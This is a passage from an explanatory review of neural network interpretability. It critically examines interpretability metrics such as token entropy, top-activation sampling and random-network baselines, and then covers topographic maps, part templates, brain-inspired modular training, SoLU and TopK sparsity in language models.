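*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's explanations, which required a neuron to fire on all the inputs that its explanation covers and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

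### Entropy over tokens

The last measure needs no explanation and no judge. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, calculate how widely a neuron's activity spreads over the vocabulary. For each token d, they add up the neuron's activations at all the places where d occurs. Dividing by the total for all tokens gives a share p_d, and the token entropy is

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d.

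This works only if none of the sums is negative. A neuron that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when every token has the same share, at about 10.4 nats for the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

A neuron with low entropy responds to few tokens, but those tokens may be unrelated in meaning. A neuron that responds equally to "apple", "Tuesday" and "carbon", and to nothing else, has an entropy of only 1.1. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that apparently fires on numbers only when they count people. Its meaning is much clearer, but its entropy would be 4.6 if its activity were spread evenly over 100 number tokens.

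Takahashi and colleagues add a semantic entropy to deal with this. They take the tokens to which a neuron responds strongly, calculate the similarity of every pair from the model's word embeddings, sort the similarities into bins, and compute the entropy of the histogram. They read a low value as a sign that the tokens belong together. But the entropy is low whenever the similarities fall into the same bin, including when all the tokens are equally unrelated.

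### When the measure repeats the training target

If a measure improves whenever the training penalty R falls, a good result shows only that training lowered R. The pictures of phone regions had this problem. A count of active units in a TopK layer would have it too, as would the accuracy of concept units on the concepts they were trained to match. Even intersection over union would be circular if training had pushed the units towards the outlines used to compute it.

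Partial circularity is harder to notice. In the narrower of the two sizes that Takahashi and colleagues examined, the TopK rule leaves at most 64 of 1,024 units active, so the average neuron is inactive on at least 93.75% of tokens. If a word occurs only a few times in the test text, a neuron will often be inactive every time by chance, which lowers the token entropy whatever the neuron responds to. The TopK layers did have lower entropy than ordinary ones, but some of the difference may come from the zeros alone. One could estimate that part by keeping only the 64 largest activations at each position in an ordinary network, without retraining, and recalculating the entropy.

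A similar problem affects the score in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025). They collect a unit's activations separately for each of several concepts, such as sport and business in news articles, and measure how far apart the distributions are. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An advantage of this score is that it uses weak activations as well as strong ones, but they also assign a 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A unit that fires only once in the whole dataset would therefore score 1, and a sparse layer is likely to have more such units.

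The designer can also introduce circularity. Someone who tries ten patterns and keeps the one with the best interpretation score has optimised for that score by hand, even though it was never part of the loss.

### Strong activations and all the others

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a test text, and only the 20 strongest firings concern music. A rater who sees those 20 will mark the neuron as interpretable, since one rule explains all of them and the requirement is 80%, even though the rule doesn't explain the other 98% of the neuron's firings.

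Automated scores can go wrong in the same way, depending on how researchers choose the active examples. Assume that the 20 music firings have a strength of 10 and the others a strength of 1, that the explanation is "music", and that the scorer makes no mistakes. Assume also that half the test examples are silent and none of these concerns music. The expected accuracy is then:

| Choice of active examples | Share about music | Accuracy |
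|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 strongest | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equally from each occupied range of strength | 50% | 0.75 |
| In proportion to strength | 17% | 0.58 |
| At random | 2% | 0.51 |

The same neuron with the same explanation can look perfect or meaningless.

A reasonable argument for giving more weight to strong firings is that they usually affect the output more. Bricken and colleagues make this argument for their network, where a feature's effect on the output scores is approximately proportional to its activation. In the example, though, music accounts for only 17% of the neuron's total activation. It would account for half only if the top 20 firings were 49 times as strong as the rest.

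How well a description fits a unit can depend on how strongly the unit fires. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 98% of the tokens on which the feature fires strongly but only 25% of those on which it barely fires. Arabic script is just 0.13% of the data, so the weak firings are not random, but "Arabic script" is a poor description of them. To avoid overlooking such cases, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activations into 11 ranges of equal width and rated them separately. They note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when raters look only at the top examples.

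A target pattern can make this bias worse. An activation function that suppresses small values tends to make a neuron's main feature dominate its strongest activations, which are the only ones the raters see. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their study saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when designers optimise for large activations with a single meaning. They write that the top examples may still reveal a neuron's main feature, but that the measure is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" when the goal is to build monosemantic models.

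Purely random examples have the opposite drawback, since a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 will rarely fire in them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recalculated their scores on random text as a control. They concluded that choosing top examples did not explain their high scores, but noted that scores on random text are probably too low for features that rarely fire. In their automated test, Bricken and colleagues compromised by drawing half the examples from across the range of activation, then used weights to correct for having picked passages where the feature fires.

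### Compared with what?

A score of 0.8 means little without a baseline. One fair baseline is an ordinary network with the same loss, since a network that predicts badly may do so little that it is easy to describe. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone can get an interpretable model by replacing the network with a linear regression, if they don't mind how badly it performs.

Models with equal loss often differ in size, however. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compares a small language model that uses a TopK rule with ordinary models at equal loss and at equal width. The TopK model scores 0.866 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for one with the same number of neurons per layer. The equal-loss model has only an eighth as many neurons per layer as the TopK model, so width accounts for part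 of the gap between them. The comparison at equal width suggests that sparsity accounts for most of it.

The apparent size of a gap also depends on how researchers express it. Korznikov and colleagues report that the sparse model scored 43% higher than the ordinary model of equal loss (0.866 against 0.605). But guessing already gives 0.5, so the sparse model's margin over chance (0.366) is about three and a half times the ordinary model's (0.105).

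Neither comparison shows how much of a score depends on the network having been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the normal models and of versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder for a fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which every occurrence of a word received new random numbers scored close to chance, so the test can give low scores.

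The overlap did not hold in the smallest models, where random networks scored clearly lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found a difference when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many features then responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

The structure that an autoencoder finds in a random network may come from the text itself. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few properties of the text and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, one for each property. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that it never learned, and an autoencoder can find it. Heap and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and a second one, that random networks make their inputs sparser, and found some evidence for both in small models.

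Their results are also evidence against treating low token entropy as a sign of progress. Features from the random networks tended to have lower entropy than those from trained ones, because they fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features.

These experiments used autoencoders, so they don't show that an untrained network with a target pattern would score well, but they do suggest testing one. For a TopK model, the baseline would be the same architecture with random weights, which Korznikov and colleagues don't include in their comparison. For a map of speech sounds, a useful baseline would be an ordinary network whose units are rearranged after training so that those with similar responses sit together. If its map looked as orderly as the one imposed in training, the penalty would have made the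 map no more orderly than rearranging the units does.

### Does a better score help anyone do anything?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared automated interpretability scores with success at steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. For example, amplifying a feature for cake should make the model write about cake. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2, separately, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

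Kendall's rank coefficient τ measures how similarly the two scores rank the autoencoders. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of autoencoders that both scores put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the autoencoder with the higher interpretation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

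Even this result may overstate the connection between interpretability and steering. When Wang and colleagues compared only autoencoders of similar sparsity, the average coefficient was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall association by improving both scores. When the team then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions when amplified, steering improved considerably, but its relation to interpretability disappeared. This is plausible because an explanation of when a feature fires can be accurate even if the feature has little influence on the output.

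The separability score did somewhat better on a different task, in which Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model without damaging the others. Whether the more separable units were useful depended on how the researchers intervened. The autoencoders, which had higher separability, gave more precise results than the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons when the researchers reduced activations selectively with their own method, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched the relevant units off completely.

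Both studies concern autoencoders, and steering and removal are only two of the things a person might want to do with a network. Even so, the studies give a designer little reason to assume that a pattern with a better interpretation score will make a network easier to control.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test of a target pattern would use a measure that training did not reward. For a speech recogniser with phone regions, raters could check for something the phone labels don't cover, such as whether some units respond to background noise. They would see inputs that activate a unit at every level from weak to strong, along with similar inputs that do not activate it, without knowing which network the unit came from. The test would also include two ordinary networks, one with the same loss and one with the same width, and an untrained network with the same pattern.

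The raters would then have to use what they had learned, for example to predict which new recordings the recogniser will get wrong, or to find the units behind a particular confusion and correct it without causing other errors. A second group would attempt the same task with the ordinary network, and a third would have only the recordings and the recogniser's transcripts. The third group is important because people can learn a lot about a network's mistakes from its output alone. If that group did as well as the first, the pattern would not have helped with this task, however high its interpretation score.

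## What do spatial layouts and part templates reveal?

With a spatial pattern, as with the smooth grid for speech, training determines what the activity in each place means. Researchers have since applied the idea to image and text networks, usually without labels for the parts or regions they hoped to find. They rarely ask people to use the resulting map, but several of their tests involve more than looking at it.

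### One peak per filter

The units of a convolutional network are also called filters, and those near the output often respond to several things, such as a cat's head and its legs. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in the last layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, without anyone labeling the parts. They reasoned that a shape repeated all over an animal is probably a texture, whereas a part such as the head appears once, so a filter for a part should have a single peak in its activation map.

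For a map of n × n positions, they define n² positive templates, one for each place where the peak could be. At a position d steps from the peak, counting horizontal and vertical steps, the template has the value

t = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1),

where τ is a small positive constant. The value is positive near the peak, zero at a distance of n/4, and negative further away. One extra template has the value −τ everywhere and stands for silence. Each filter belongs to the category whose images activate it most. Its map should match a positive template on those images and the silent one on all others.

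The loss for a filter is the negative mutual information between its maps x and the templates T:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)], with p(x|T) = exp(Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ) / Z_T.

Here p(T) is the same for every template, and Z_T makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is low when it is clear which template each map fits. Apart from a constant, the loss is the uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category plus the uncertainty about where the peak is.

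The network also uses the templates as masks. It finds the highest point of each map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose an 8 × 8 map has an activation of 10 at a cat's ear and 8 at a paw six steps away. The template centred on the ear is τ at the ear and −τ at the paw, so the fit is 10τ − 8τ = 2τ. Without the paw's activation, the fit would be 10τ, so training pushes that activation down. Even before training does this, the mask keeps the paw's activation from reaching the next layer.

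To score the filters, Zhang and colleagues adapted the overlap measure from Network Dissection. For each filter they counted the images in which its active region overlapped a labelled part with an intersection over union above 0.2, and kept the share for the best-matching part. For networks that each recognise one of six animal categories, the average scores and accuracies were:

| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, templates | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, templates |
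|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

With templates, VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%, though the loss of accuracy looks small. When one network had to tell many categories apart, the templates improved accuracy by 0.5 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters made later learning easier. The improvement may also come from an extra convolutional layer, which they added to the networks with templates but don't mention adding to the ordinary ones.

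*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of this work, claims that having at most one peak "ensures each filter to represent a specific object part", but this doesn't follow. The loss compares each map with the templates, but doesn't compare what lies under the peak across images. A filter could peak at the ear in some images and at the paw in others. Training discourages this when both are visible, because a map with two peaks fits the templates poorly. But if two parts seldom appear in the same image, a filter can respond to both with almost no increase in the loss, just as rare features can share neurons with little interference.

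The part scores are better evidence than the peaks, but they are biased towards the templates. Zhang and colleagues scored the template networks' maps after the mask had removed activity far from the peak, but scored the ordinary networks' maps without a mask. Applying the same mask to both before scoring would have shown how much of the gap comes from training. The parts are also broad. "Head" includes the eyes, ears and nose, so a filter that alternates between an eye and an ear can still get a high score.

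A second measure is how much the distance from each map's highest point to landmarks such as the head varies between images. Masking doesn't move the highest point, so this measure avoids the problem with the mask. On 30 animal categories, the average variation for VGG-16 fell from 14.4% of the image's diagonal to 8.5%. The peaks therefore stay closer to the same place on the animal, at least in the 100 images with the strongest activations, the only ones this measure uses. Together, the two measures make it likely that many filters favour one region of the body, but they don't show that a filter detects one part and nothing else.

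The filters suggest that the networks mostly recognised animals by their heads, something the accuracy figures don't show. Covering the heads in test images would be a simple way to check.

### Neighbours that respond alike

In the brain's cortex, nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. Networks that imitate this arrangement are called topographic. Most of their designers want to model the brain and see easier interpretation as a welcome by-product. *Topoformer* (2025) applies the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by restricting some connections in the attention layers to nearby units on a grid.

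The more common method is a penalty. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, place the 784 units of each layer of a small language model on a 28 × 28 grid. For every pair of units in a neighbourhood, they calculate the correlation r between the two units' activations over a batch of text, and the inverse of the distance between them, d. The penalty is

½(1 − corr(r, d)),

where corr is the correlation across all the pairs. It is 0 when units become less correlated in exact proportion to the fall in inverse distance, and 1 when the relation is the reverse.

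In a row of three units spaced one step apart, the two neighbouring pairs have an inverse distance of 1 and the outer pair has 0.5. The penalty is 0 if activations have a correlation of 0.8 within each neighbouring pair and 0.2 within the outer pair. It is also 0 if those correlations are 0.04 and 0.01, because only their relative sizes matter. A map can therefore count as perfectly smooth even when its units' activations are almost uncorrelated.

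The network can also pass one map from layer to layer instead of learning a new one. To prevent this, Rathi and colleagues shuffle the positions of the units separately for each layer.

Other designers penalise differences between weights. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, lay out each unit's incoming weights at its position on a sheet, blur the sheet, and reward similarity between the original and the blurred version:

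L = L_task − τ · (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′),

where Cᵢ is the sheet for one of the N inputs and Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy. Strictly speaking, this is a target for weights, but units with similar incoming weights also have similar activations. In *Beyond topography* (2025), a comparison of both approaches in image networks, the weight penalty produced smooth maps. The activation penalty produced pairs of very similar units next to units that were less alike, which satisfied the local constraint without forming larger regions.

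### What the clusters respond to

To find out what a region responds to, researchers borrow a method from brain imaging. They show the network two kinds of input, such as nouns and verbs, and map which units respond more to one than to the other. Moran's I, a statistic that compares each unit with its neighbours, then measures how clustered the map is. It is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 for large uniform patches. Rathi and colleagues also smoothed the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neurons. For nouns against verbs, they found:

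| Network | Single units | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary network | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Human brain data scored 0.96. The smoothing alone raised the ordinary network's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so the single-unit scores are more informative about the networks themselves.

Topoformer has the highest scores, yet only about 11% of its units reliably distinguished nouns from verbs. With a second set of words, no unit did, although Moran's I was still at least 0.60. A design that makes neighbouring units alike tends to raise Moran's I whether or not the contrast matters to the network. TopoLM's clusters are more informative because they depended on the type of word. Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete nouns and verbs but only 0.23 for abstract ones, which agrees with a brain study. The two models also differ in training data and design, so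 this isn't a controlled comparison.

In one of their image networks, Deb and colleagues found regions for faces, bodies and scenes. The maps for faces and bodies were similar (structural similarity 0.79), whereas those for faces and scenes were opposed (−0.41). The brain has a comparable arrangement. In all these studies, the experimenters chose the categories, so a region labelled "faces" is one that responds more strongly to faces than to the other categories tested. It may respond even more strongly to something they didn't test.

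In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model for images, sound and text, with all its layers on one continuous sheet. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed regions for faces, scenes, speech and other categories, which the researchers then interfered with. Some of the regions' preferences were slight. Units in the face region responded 0.36 standard deviations more strongly to faces, and the preference was only 0.15 in a region for reasoning about other people's beliefs.

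Even so, suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images reduced face identification almost to zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for other categories hardly affected face identification. Stimulating 15% of the face units instead made the model's output indicate a face for nearly every input.

This is strong evidence that the units matter for recognising faces, but weaker evidence that the map matters. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by their responses, and they note that the same method allows similar ablations in models without a map. The map helps by placing the units together, so a person can see and target them as one region.

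The effects on performance varied:

| Model | Test | Ordinary | Topographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP (grammar) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (language tasks) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (image, sound and text) | 43.7% | 43.8% |

TopoLM's loss on new text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the ordinary network, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 10% lower, as a geometric average. Rathi and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop in performance as virtually nil. Topo-Omni had an easier task, because its training started from a capable model and rewarded it for reproducing that model's outputs. Among the TopoNets, the drop in performance depended on the strength of the penalty. An image network with the penalty in eight places lost 3% in accuracy, and the one with the strongest penalty lost 25%.

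### Making connections short

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, tries to make the wiring itself readable. It gives every neuron a position and charges for each connection in proportion to its length and the size of its weight:

L = L_task + λ Σ d|w|, with d = A|x − x′| + y.

This formula omits a similar penalty for biases. The positions x and x′ are fractions of a layer's width, and y is the fixed distance between layers. When A is zero, this is the standard L1 penalty, which penalises weights by size, regardless of position. Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y = 0.1 for their first tasks. A connection straight up has a length of 0.1, and one that crosses a quarter of the layer has a length of 0.6, so its penalty is six times as large for the same weight.

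Small adjustments to the weights can leave two neurons stuck far apart, because moving a connection gradually would first make the predictions worse. The method therefore periodically swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, when doing so would shorten the wiring. These swaps leave the predictions unchanged because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

On one small problem, computing x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs, a network split into two separate parts, one for each formula. On another, computing √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer of the network kept a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the sum under the root. On a third, a network learned to combine rearrangements of four objects using only nine active neurons in its first layer, one of which indicated whether a rearrangement was even or odd.

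The loss of accuracy was small in absolute terms. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other classification tasks. But on the two formula tasks where the ordinary network was most precise, the error became about eight and eleven times as large.

The most instructive case is addition modulo 59, where the sum starts again from zero after 58. The trained network had three visibly separate modules, but the wiring didn't show what each did. Liu and colleagues plotted how each module represented the numbers and found two circles and a shape like a bow tie. When they switched off one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. They compare this to majority voting, but losing one of three voters who are each usually right should do little harm. The result fits better with modules that each supply something the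 others lack.

Later work has extended the method to other settings. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies it to recurrent networks, which process their inputs over time, with a single network learning 20 tasks. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether it helps an automatic search for circuits, the small groups of neurons responsible for a particular behaviour. Nainani searched a digit recogniser for neurons that detect closed loops, by copying activations from an image of an 8 into the network's processing of a 3. Nainani compared five kinds of training and reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits in less time. The comparison included networks trained with only the L1 penalty, which helps to separate the benefits of locality and sparsity. However, recognising handwritten digits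 is a very small test.

### Fewer things to inspect

All these layouts show which units belong together, but researchers must still find out what each group does. For example, Deb and colleagues mapped how quickly the influence of earlier words on each unit in their language model faded, expecting one of two known patterns. They found clusters for both patterns, and another cluster that neither pattern explained and whose function the map did not show.

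A smoothness penalty doesn't determine where a function will appear. Rotating or reflecting a square grid changes none of the distances between units, so the penalty stays the same. The noun region could be in any corner, and researchers must find it again each time they train a network. In the phone grid for speech, by contrast, the designers chose each phone's position in advance.

Defenders of maps can reply that interpreting 20 regions is far less work than interpreting 1,000 units. If every 7 × 7 patch of TopoLM's grid had one function, a person would need to examine 16 patches in each layer instead of 784 units. The saving depends on how much the units in a patch have in common, and the smoothness penalty alone doesn't guarantee that they share a function.

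The clearest support comes from the networks with short connections, where nine active neurons are few enough to examine one by one. For larger networks the evidence is indirect. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances of a layer's activity along its principal directions. This measure ranges from 1, when only one direction varies, to the number of directions, when all vary equally. Effective dimensionality fell as the maps became smoother, in both image and language networks, so there were fewer independent patterns of activity to explain. They also shrank the sheets of weights in their language model by 80% with little loss of performance, especially when the penalty was strong, so neighbouring units must have been largely redundant.

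Nainani's faster search also seems to support the reply, but as described, it tests the neurons one by one and doesn't use their positions. Any gain must therefore come from changes in the weights rather than from someone reading the map.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) test this more directly in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained image transformers with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring units' weights. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied their activations into the network's processing of an image from another class. In ordinary networks, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio rose to 2.79, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The average selectivity of single units barely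 changed, from 0.234 to 0.236, on a scale from 0 (equal activity on all classes) to 1 (activity on only one).

The 16 units that Ranka and colleagues selected were hardly clustered, although the researchers conclude that the penalty gathers causal influence into local clusters. They selected the units by activation, not by position. The average distance between two of the units was 9.9 steps on the grid, compared with 10.6 both in the ordinary network and for units chosen at random. In a 4 × 4 block, it would be about 2.1. Searching one small patch of the map for a class would therefore have missed most of the units that mattered.

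## Can sparse activation make each neuron stand for one thing?

A spatial penalty governs how units relate to their neighbours, and it hardly changed how selective single units were in the image transformers of Ranka and colleagues. Limiting how many neurons can fire at once acts on each neuron more directly, and researchers have tried this mainly in language models.

These models are transformers, built from a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. The blocks add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. The neurons of a language model are usually understood to be the hidden units of its MLPs.

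### Why a limit might help

An MLP neuron has fixed output weights, so whenever it fires it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron fires on both river names and days of the week. Its vector can't suit both, so after "Danube" it raises the probability of some words that belong after "Tuesday". In an ordinary layer, hundreds of other neurons fire at the same time and can cancel the error. If only one neuron may fire, the error remains, because the layer's output points in the same direction after a river as after a day. Using a separate neuron for each then lowers the loss, if the layer has enough neurons. A narrow layer would still have to reuse neurons, so designers combine a low limit on active neurons with a wide layer.

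The argument weakens once two neurons can fire together, because the network can then represent rivers by neurons 1 and 2 and days by neurons 1 and 3, giving neuron 1 two meanings. A layer that activates 8 of its 8,192 neurons has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible combinations. Sparsity therefore discourages sharing neurons between concepts but doesn't rule it out, and only experiments can show how far neurons specialise.

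### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried a soft version of the limit in 2022. Many language models use an activation function called GELU, which roughly multiplies each neuron's sum by a sigmoid of that same sum. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, so the multiplier also depends on the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

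In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns the input (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron keeps 95% of its size, while a feature spread over all four keeps only a quarter. Large values also suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, straight after SoLU. With it, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%. But rescaling can restore features that SoLU had shrunk, so the LayerNorm may have undone part of the intended effect.

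For networks with 1 to 40 layers, raters in the blinded study judged about 35% of the neurons in ordinary models interpretable and about 60% of those in SoLU models. Some of this gain may not come from SoLU, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two.

In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. This nine-point gain is about one standard error, so it is consistent with no benefit at that size. It is also weak evidence that the benefit shrank, because it differs from the average gain of 25 points across four sizes by less than two standard errors. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in a minute or two.

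The percentages are based on each neuron's strongest firings, which SoLU favours by design, so some individual neurons are better evidence. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the output is simple enough to read from its weights. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that fires on base64 text, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights make further base64 strings more likely and common English words less likely, which is consistent with the text it fires on.

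Neurons in the larger models suggested that early and late layers have different roles. Some early neurons give a token its meaning in context. For example, three neurons fire on the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Some late neurons help to spell words out, such as one that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in interpreting early MLP neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort.

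### A hard limit on the residual stream

SoLU shrinks weak activations but never removes them. Takahashi and colleagues used the stricter TopK rule, which sets all but the k largest values to zero. They applied it with k = 64 to the vector passed between blocks, which has 1,024 or 2,048 entries in their models. A "neuron" in their work is one entry of this vector. They did not apply the rule to the last two blocks of each model.

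Applying the rule from the first step of training would be a shock to a network that starts out dense, so they introduced it gradually:

yᵢ = αf(xᵢ) + (1 − α)f(xᵢ)mᵢ,

where f is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU, and mᵢ is 1 for the k largest values and 0 for the rest. The factor α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. A neuron outside the top 64 with f(xᵢ) = 3 passes on 3 at the start, 1.5 when α is a half, and nothing afterwards. Takahashi and colleagues report that training converged much better this way.

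In the 24-layer TopK models, the average token entropy was between 6 and 7 in every layer that limited how many neurons could fire. It rose sharply in the last two layers, which had no limit. In the ordinary 24-layer models, it was about 9.4 in the first layers and between 8 and 9 near the output.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. A neuron that spread its activity evenly over 400 to 1,100 different tokens would have an entropy of 6 to 7, so these neurons are still far from standing for one word each. The zeros alone could account for part of the difference, including the rise in the last two layers. The baseline is also weak. The entries of an ordinary transformer's residual stream form no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect each one to mean something. The ordinary model's MLP neurons would have been a stronger baseline.

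Takahashi and colleagues also tried steering. They picked neurons with low semantic entropy, named each one after the tokens that activated it most, and added a constant to its activation at every position while the model continued the words "Once upon a time". The "history" neuron produced a passage about what the Greeks and Romans called primitive, and the "science" neuron produced a story with scientists in it. The "number" neuron produced little more than a string of number words. The "work" neuron produced a muddled passage about a power plant and an engine, and the published excerpt never mentions work. The neurons clearly affect the output, but Takahashi and colleagues give only one sample for each, with no ratings and no comparison with neurons from an ordinary model.

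A more distinctive benefit is that a neuron keeps the same position in the stream, so researchers can follow it through training. Takahashi and colleagues did this with the "work" neuron, which is entry 894. In the first thousand steps it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly all of them. Sparse autoencoders make this kind of tracking difficult, because two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

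### What the limit cost

Takahashi and colleagues write that the limit doesn't materially degrade performance, and that in their largest model the accuracies differ by "just a few points". Their own results for that model, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, show otherwise (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | Guessing | Ordinary | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
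| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 25 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 38.8 | 35.1 |

The TopK model lost about four fifths of the ordinary model's margin over guessing on ARC-Easy, and more than three quarters on HellaSwag. The two models scored similarly on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the ordinary model barely beat guessing on those, so there was little margin to lose. LAMBADA is the only benchmark that supports the claim.

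The limit looks less harmful when measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On text like the training data, the limit raised perplexity from 9.3 to 11.6. That is about as much harm as halving the width, since an ordinary model with the same depth and half the width had a perplexity of 11.8. The limit did more harm than that on other tests. The narrower model scored 56.3% on ARC-Easy and 32.1% on HellaSwag, far better than the TopK model, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.0, against 22.0 for the TopK model. Perhaps the limit makes it harder for a model to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar material, though the experiments don't test this.

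Extra width helped only partly. An eight-layer TopK model of width 8,192 scored 39.1% on ARC-Easy, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary eight-layer model of width 1,024.

Other experiments measured how the limit affects perplexity in eight-layer models with a width of 1,024. Perplexity was 14.7 in the ordinary model, 15.8 with a limit of 512 neurons (half the total), 16.1 with a limit of 64 and 18.8 with a limit of 8. Much of the increase therefore came from having any limit at all. Free layers at the end lowered perplexity, from 19.4 with none to 17.1 with one and 16.1 with two. The accuracies from these experiments are of little use because several different models have identical scores on all six tests, which looks like a copying error.

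### Eight neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues published in October 2026 applies TopK inside the MLP and leaves the residual stream alone. Its MLP computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

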